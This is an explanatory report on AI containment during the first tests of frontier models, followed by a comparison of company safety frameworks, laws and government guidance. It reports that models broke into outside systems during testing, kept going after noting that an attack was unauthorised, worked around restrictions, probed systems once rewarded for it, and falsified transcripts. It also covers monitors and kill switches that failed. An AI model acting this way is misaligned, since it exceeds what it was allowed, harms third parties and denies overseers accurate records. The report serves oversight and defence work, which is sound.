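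The two cases are hard to compare directly. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it had just had a serious breach and was already rebuilding its research environment. Astra also behaved better. In a simulated version of ExploitGym's hardest tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra's good record may therefore owe as much to its training as to its containment.

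### The September failure

The stricter controls failed within a month of the restart. On 20 September, an internal research model was being trained on a search task that used a stored copy of the web. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model reached a public chatbot service.

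OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. This was a control argument, so it depended on those controls working. The company stopped the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the "kill switch" failed.

On 25 or 26 September OpenAI extended the pause to all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It did so within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing several summer incidents on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one of them, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

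OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with training cut off from the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day suspension, which fits the run that stopped on 20 September, but the wider pause lasted less than a week.

In October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻 (2026), a Chinese financial news service. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

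### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

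A model that treats its environment as a simulation has little reason for caution, so the instruction removed a safeguard that might have limited the damage. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported a wider set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

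One of these cases is a problem for any scheme that matches containment to capability. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The model needed no dangerous ability to fill in a web form. A developer that isolated only its strongest models would have let Haiku use the internet, whereas Anthropic's new rule covers every model it tests.

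Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN described Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google had confirmed its own.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI evidently knew about the danger in general. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already shown that frontier models were probably capable of such an attack. The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer had publicly described precautions against almost exactly this scenario two weeks earlier. Some of the evidence still suggests that OpenAI underestimated its models. It seems to have missed how much more this one could do when many copies worked together for days.

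Other critics blame the test environment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, says it was never truly sealed off because the agents could still connect to a supporting service. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the incident more a failure of basic engineering than of alignment, and argues that agents should never be able to alter the records of their own actions. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though OpenAI says the attempts it saw did not affect the logs its monitors use. Misconfiguration explains even better how the models in Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September run reached the internet.

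OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the breach to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside their task, and such probing became more common. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but that it shouldn't imply malicious goals.

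Training and instructions also made a large difference. In a test that OpenAI built afterward, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is good evidence that misalignment contributed. But developers can't use those protections in every test, because some may hide the abilities the test is meant to measure. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent further incidents.

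Mishandled warnings are the most important explanation for the Hugging Face breach. By 5 July OpenAI had evidence of the unapproved messages, the unauthorised internet access and the model's ability to compromise an internal service, but nobody had connected these findings. If the company had stopped the tests on 27 June, it would have had two weeks to investigate before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This explanation fits the September failure less well, because the main problem then was an error in a control that OpenAI believed was working.

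### What a stricter start would have prevented

A stricter starting level would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The agents would have had no supporting service with a path to the internet, and reasoning monitors would have been running from the beginning. Containment might still have failed, since the agents discovered several previously unknown flaws, but they would have had to get past independent barriers without triggering an alert.

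Anthropic's four break-ins would also have been much less likely if its tests had started with no live internet access and someone had checked that the connection was closed. OpenAI's September run shows why the check is essential. That run was already supposed to be offline, so choosing a stricter level without checking that it was in force would have changed nothing.

Strict containment could have reduced the harm from training that rewarded bad behaviour and from staff not responding properly to alerts, by keeping the agents away from outsiders' systems. It would also have given OpenAI more time to correct these mistakes, but it would not have prevented them.

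### Warning signs for an auditor

Most of the problems left evidence before or soon after the harm, and an auditor could have asked for it.

| Warning sign | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring is weakest where safeguards are lowest | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests |
| Staff continue a test after an alert without giving a reason | OpenAI's account gives none for 27 June |
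| A test resumes as soon as staff have repaired the damage | OpenAI resumed cyber tests two days after finding the compromise |
| Teams don't share what they see | Leaders handling the July alert did not know the significance of what a team saw in May |
| Cheating becomes more common during training | Agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks |
| Nobody has tested a claim that a model is offline | Misconfigurations connected models at both OpenAI and Anthropic |
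| Outsiders wait months to hear about an incident | OpenAI told Australia about a breach of its health-care system after 84 days |

The information about the Australian delay comes from the MIT Technology Review interview that *Media Monitor* summarised. Late discoveries are worth investigating even when the damage is small, because they suggest the developer may not know about other incidents. OpenAI has since begun reviewing its agents' activity back to January 2026.

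An auditor should also look at the test tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing every unsolved task would make the test too easy to measure a stronger model, so OpenAI is instead training models to report a broken task or stop safely. Until that works reliably, a developer can check which tasks are possible, then limit the time agents spend on the rest and monitor those runs most closely.

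## What company safety frameworks commit to doing first

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it promises at each capability threshold. How well a framework handles a model whose capabilities are still unknown depends on what containment applies before there are any test results, when the first test takes place, what the company does if the results are inconclusive, and whether the rules cover training and internal deployment or only release.

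Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so what they commit to depends on the version. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as the latest. OpenAI's main framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. The Google DeepMind framework discussed below is the third version, from September 2025.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

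Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic could keep this promise only if it could tell when the next level was near.

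Later versions planned for safeguards not being ready in time. In the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if it could not implement the required ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, changed the approach. In the current version (2026), the company argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it expects to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

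What Anthropic recommends for the industry can differ greatly from what it plans to do itself. For models that could replace the few experts able to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The other thresholds cover help with known weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of AI research.

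Anthropic accepts that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that all AI developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. That is reasonable for unfamiliar risks, but checking such an argument is much harder for an auditor than checking that a network connection is closed. Anthropic's policy also sets no starting level of containment for an untested model and no date for the model's first dangerous-capability test.

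Under its safety framework, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones it has found to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. If it finds such a model in internal use between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding. If staff started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic recognised the greater risk on 1 April, it could comply by publishing on 1 May, two months after use began.

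One useful way to handle some inconclusive results is to apply a precaution to every model above a certain capability level, which avoids a difficult judgment about each one. Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it reported that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, so it wrote the sabotage report. Other developers could copy this approach, although a report does not limit what the model can access.

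### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic came closer to choosing protections before measuring a model. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that the model was well below its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on related tasks, and the company expected future models to be near or over the threshold soon.

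Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to give its next, most advanced model the ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. The company wanted the protections ready before a model needed them, and it expected to improve them with practice.

The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic still could not say whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and noted that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to it. In May 2025 Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 while it continued the evaluation, and kept the option of returning to the weaker ASL-2 protections. It concluded that the model didn't need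 ASL-4, the next level up.

The ASL-3 protections included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic had tested an earlier version of these filters in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four answered all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. The filters on Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge, so they may have been easier to defeat.

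Anthropic limited how quickly data could leave its network and required two people to authorise certain actions. These controls helped protect the weights from outside thieves. But under a revision of the policy that took effect the same month, ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic made good use of a forecast when it decided to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4. It had several months to prepare because it acted on the trend in its earlier models, and it did not make the precaution depend on an uncertain test result. But it activated ASL-3 as part of the launch, and the new filters applied to public use, so the decision did not settle how to contain Opus 4 during its first tests.

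### From a 24-hour review to a 14-day wait

In February 2026, Anthropic moved its precautions earlier by reviewing Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it tools that could act on internal systems. Version 3.4 of the policy makes a senior official responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions, but it doesn't require this review or specify its length or tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on review before internal deployment, so the practice has continued in some form.

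In the same report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they might be stronger than it believes. A 24-hour review can't do much to settle that doubt. UK AISI's experiment on sandbagging showed how hard it is to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including postponing pretraining of the company's next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay.

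Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also limited internal deployment of one frontier model until it has done more testing, and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

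As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In the test sequence described earlier, two weeks would cover the automated tests and about half of the tailored elicitation, but not the expert work or outside testing. Amodei recommends that legislation require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which would leave time for most or all of the 11-week sequence.

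The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
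| 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |

The six-week delay has such a small effect partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which the company expects to make up some of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimates for the longer waits are also very uncertain, and the last one generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If a company applied it only to major new models, staff could keep using improved versions of an older model in the meantime.

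These estimates show how much the measures delay AI progress but don't show how much safer they make each model. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if it slows progress by only two days, because the protections would be in place when training starts. A 14-day wait helps with containment only if staff use it to test the model thoroughly, under limits strict enough for the capabilities it might turn out to have.

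### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, for example, by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create new ways of causing such harm, for example, by attacking many well-defended systems without human help.

The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, acknowledges that they had little practical effect, since every decent new model was at least Medium and OpenAI could release Medium models. But it argues that having four levels helped people judge how close a model was to serious danger. A developer that drops the lower levels needs another way to notice when a model is approaching High.

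OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a High model, and during development too for a Critical model. This makes sense if the danger from a High model comes mainly from outside users, who can't reach it before release. A Critical model could do enormous harm from inside the company.

The events of 2026 showed the weakness of this division. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. A developer could therefore follow the rule about Critical models exactly and still run a model that could break into another company. Testers also often remove the safeguards that made the High rating acceptable.

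The framework does give some attention to internal use. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the new treatment of misalignment during internal deployment as much better than the first version's single sentence on alignment. But it criticises OpenAI for not stating how confident the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

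In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. It says risk assessment may take place throughout a model's life, but schedules the main suite of automated tests only before deployment. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

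### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI explains more clearly than most companies how it handles inconclusive results. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as showing the minimum a model can do, and reports that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability as a precaution in July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent, a product that let a model browse the web and use software for a user. It turned on the matching safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

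This rule rightly applies safeguards before there is definitive evidence that they are needed. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have released both systems without the safeguards while it looked. The High level requires deployment safeguards, so the 2025 decisions mainly affected what users could do with the models. When OpenAI applied the same rule to Astra in August 2026, the level in doubt was Critical, so the precaution also changed how staff could train and test the model.

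The rule still depends on a first test result. OpenAI had been testing Astra for a few days before the precautionary rating existed, so someone had to choose the containment for those tests without that rating.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Later that month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that models were reaching critical thresholds that OpenAI had mostly written in 2023. The company also said it was introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and using stronger ones when it scales up post-training.

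OpenAI has set out some of its new approach in separate documents. The three-stage scheme it published in November isolates models during research whatever their rating, which fixes a major weakness of the 2025 framework. OpenAI should make this rule part of the rewritten framework, where outsiders can more easily hold the company to it.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It runs early-warning evaluations for each level and sets an alert threshold below that level. The alert should go off early enough that the model won't reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

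In the invented cyber example, suppose the critical level corresponds to passing 40% of the tasks and the developer wants room for a tenfold increase in effective compute. That increase would add 0.95 to the log-odds, so the alert should go off at about 20%. A model that scores 25% would still be below the critical level, but the developer would have to start preparing stronger safeguards.

In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the company's first level of cyber risk, but not the level itself. The company responded by testing cyber ability more often and speeding up work on safeguards. This is how the system should work, because the company learned of the danger while it still had time to prepare.

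Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that can reason about a problem for much longer. Google found that it had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google had not established whether the model had reached the critical level, so it released Deep Think in August 2025 with additional safeguards while it continued the evaluation.

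Anthropic and OpenAI made very similar decisions in 2025, although only Google DeepMind had an alert threshold designed for such cases. A formal alert starts the response automatically, whereas a company without one has to decide each time whether a result is worrying enough. But the alert depends on a test score, so it can't protect anyone during the first test, and it will go off too late if testers draw out too little of the model's ability.

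Google DeepMind already reviewed the safety case for a model that had reached a critical level before launching it externally. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. A small first test is not a large-scale deployment, so this change helps more in the months after testing than during the test.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

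The other large American developers published less detailed frameworks. The table compares the versions from 2025.

| Company | When it tests | Response to a dangerous result | Coverage before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | During development and before release | Withhold a High-risk model; stop developing a Critical one | Only a small group may use such models |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment | Assess further and add safeguards; pause if they are inadequate | The company may pause development |
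| Amazon | During training and before deployment | Add safeguards before deployment | Mainly security for the model |
| xAI | On set benchmarks before deployment | Keep harmful answers and dishonesty within numerical limits | Mainly information security |

None of these companies sets a starting level of containment for a model that has no test results. They also leave most decisions about inconclusive results to judgment. Microsoft's early tests are the most useful for deciding containment before dangerous capabilities are known, because they look for general signs of ability during pretraining and can prompt a deeper assessment. Meta's restrictions on staff access are also sensible, but they begin only after Meta has assessed the model as High or Critical.

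xAI was unusual in publishing exact limits. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. An auditor can easily check such numbers, but they measure how a model behaves, not what it is able to do. A highly capable model that refuses every dangerous request would pass the first limit. That result would say little about how to contain a version whose refusals the testers had removed.

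### Independent ratings

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could improve considerably by copying each other, since one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published scores for individual frameworks in July 2025. The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, covers each company's conduct as well as its framework. A panel of experts reviews the evidence and gives grades from A to F.

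| Company | SaferAI framework score, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

Both methods put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but they gave conflicting results for Meta and Google DeepMind. A company can write a fairly good framework and do poorly on other safety work, or the reverse. These ratings predate the changes of 2026, including Anthropic's decision to separate its own plans from its industry recommendations.

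OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest framework scores in 2025, but models from both companies broke into outside systems in 2026. The ratings cover other important matters, such as who is responsible for risk and what the company publishes, but a developer can score well without saying how it will contain a model during its first cyber test.

The ratings also don't show whether staff follow the framework. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that one set of evaluations had finished three days late. More seriously, some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the resulting risk low. Under the current policy, it commissions an outside compliance review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not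 whether the results were safe.

### The criticism of rules centred on release

Well before the incidents of 2026, METR and Apollo Research criticised frameworks for focusing on release. METR mainly objected that theft, insider misuse and unauthorised actions by a model can all happen before release. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research added that a company could use its best internal models to speed up its own AI research. Each model would help build the next, and the company could advance a long way before outsiders or even most of its staff understood what it had. They proposed that frameworks cover internal systems and that companies set written rules for who may use them and for what.

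The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this criticism, because a rule that took effect at release would not have applied to a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

In response to such concerns, companies have adopted measures that apply before release, including Google DeepMind's review of large internal deployments and OpenAI's isolation of models during research. Anthropic now has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and it expects the most relevant setting in the near term to be AI companies' own internal use. In September 2026 it also promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei says these evaluators have since begun work, with roughly the same access as employees.

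Outside evaluators working inside a company can learn things that no published framework would show, such as whether staff closed a network connection or whether a review had enough time. They are most useful if they see a test plan before the test begins. An evaluator who arrives when the model is ready for release can only examine records of earlier tests.

Amodei also wants the law to require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. This goes further than Anthropic's own policy, which requires periodic reports and an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is riskier. Lifland supports the proposal but thinks slowing AI safely would take years and an international agreement, because nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligent system.

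Anthropic's main reason for not adopting stricter rules on its own is that less careful competitors would move ahead. It has promised that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. Concern about competitors is a reasonable objection to a rule that could stop development for months, but a much weaker reason not to promise basic containment for a first test, since a developer can close an internet connection and check that it is closed without falling behind.

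### Which commitments apply before measurement

A company can restrict every new model from the start or wait for a result that triggers the restriction. The table sorts the main commitments by which of these approaches they take.

| Commitment | Applies before the new model's results? | Where the company made it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI isolates models during research | Yes | Separate document, November 2026 |
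| Anthropic keeps its internal evaluations off the live internet | Yes | Incident report, October 2026 |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Yes | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
| OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of Critical models | No | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind responds when a model reaches an alert threshold | No | Frontier Safety Framework |
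| Anthropic publishes an analysis of riskier internal models | No | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Meta restricts staff access to High and Critical models | No | Frontier AI Framework |

OpenAI and Anthropic have decided on some containment measures before testing a model's capabilities, but outside their main frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework triggers a response earlier than the others because it includes alerts, and Microsoft's tests during pretraining could have a similar effect, but both companies still need a test score before they act. Meta, Amazon and xAI also act mainly on test results.

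A company can abandon a safety rule more easily if the rule isn't in its formal policy. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it has to publish the new version with a record of the differences. The 14-day wait is an experiment that Amodei announced in an essay, and Anthropic has only suspended live internet access for its evaluations. It could end either measure without revising the policy, perhaps when a promising new model makes the restriction most inconvenient. Amodei hopes to formalise the November measures over time, and the rules for a model's first run should be among the first that Anthropic formalises.

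## What laws and governments require before release

Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to manage some risks before release, and New York's will do so from January 2027. All three let developers decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks, so a framework can be lawful without covering the first test.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
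|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty before release | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on internal risks | Nearly the same as California's |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Nearly the same as California's |
| Start date | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
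| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the EU duties began. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### Europe's Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details the duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

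A signatory defines tiers of risk and the safeguards for each, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It also sets trigger points for "lighter-touch" tests throughout a model's life, which can be simple and automated. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or the tools a model receives. The signatory must complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market.

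When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory must include a safety margin for abilities that testers failed to draw out, improvement after the test, and safeguards that fail. The first two are much like the allowances in the invented cyber example. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory can't simply continue development.

The Code lets developers introduce security measures in stages as a model's capabilities increase. This is practical for a training run that lasts months, but a developer that underestimates its model's capabilities will introduce the measures too late.

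The EU rules may also not fully cover a model that never leaves the company. Delaney and colleagues note that the Code counts a developer's own use of a model as "use" and requires protection against insiders and against models copying themselves out. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers a research model it never plans to release, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

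### California and New York

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk broadly enough to cover risks from a model's first test. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" if that activity could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage such risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

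Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for a company's framework, although the company must follow the one it publishes. Connecting a new model to the internet could break the law if the framework promised to test every new model offline, but the engineer would be free to connect it if the framework didn't mention internet access. Companies therefore have a legal reason to leave their strictest promises out of their frameworks, even though auditors would most like to find them there.

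Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The bill at one point included public disclosure, but the Legislature removed it and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the accompanying committee papers. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that the public report is due only when a developer makes a new model available to third parties.

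California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. A model could therefore break into another company's systems during a test without the developer having to report it under SB 53.

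### Triggers based on training compute

A developer can work out whether these laws will cover a model before it starts training. A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU threshold and below California's, although later reinforcement learning also counts toward the total.

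SB 53 and the AI Act set thresholds for training compute, so they can apply before a model is finished. SB 53 covers a company that has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross its threshold. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold. A trigger based on measured capability couldn't create a duty this early, because someone would have to run the model first.

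Compute is a poor guide to danger. If better training methods cut the compute needed by four-fifths, a model as capable as an older one trained with 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁵, and California's law would not cover it. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

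Lawmakers could use compute to decide which models start under strict containment and test results to decide which ones can leave it.

### A first test under the three laws

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and already has frameworks in both states. In 2027 it trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|
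| 1 February | Settles its training plan | Notify the European Commission within two weeks |
| 1 March | Starts training | Protect the weights, in stages if it chooses |
| 1 June | Runs the first cyber test on a checkpoint | Follow whatever its own frameworks say about testing |
| 1 July | Lets staff use the model widely | Review its safeguards, and cover internal risks in its next summary to California |
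| 1 September | Releases the model | Complete the full EU assessment and publish a report under the state laws |

None of the laws specifies whether the engineer may connect the test machine to the internet on 1 June. The closest is the EU requirement to continue development only if the risk is acceptable. The developer judges this itself, and on 1 June it doesn't yet have the test results.

### Guidance on securing the tests

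Government guidance from October 2026 is much more specific about the test, but it is voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA, three US agencies responsible for technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity, published it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is especially relevant to models that are not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards.

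The agencies recommend that before a run, developers limit a model's access to what the task needs, allow network connections only to approved destinations, and look for any way the model could copy its weights. Developers should also tell the model exactly where its task ends. In Anthropic's break-ins, testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation. Staff should rehearse their response to an incident and give outsiders a way to report one. A reporting channel might have saved time in July, when Hugging Face knew about its breach before OpenAI did.

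One recommendation for dealing with unknown capabilities is that developers design their security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A developer that follows it doesn't need a high score on cyber evaluations, or even a forecast of one, to justify strong isolation.

The agencies also define an incident more broadly than California does, including any significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. Under this definition, the unauthorised access that OpenAI found on 5 July would have been an incident by itself. They advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before resuming, which goes further than the repairs OpenAI made before restarting its tests.

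Federal agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain a model (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). This may be their hardest advice to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because people can't read the volume of data that agents produce. A network block that works whether or not anyone reads the logs is therefore particularly valuable. The agencies also want senior executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

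The Australian Signals Directorate followed on 12 November with its guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to use credentials that expire quickly, and to test the emergency shutdown. It warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

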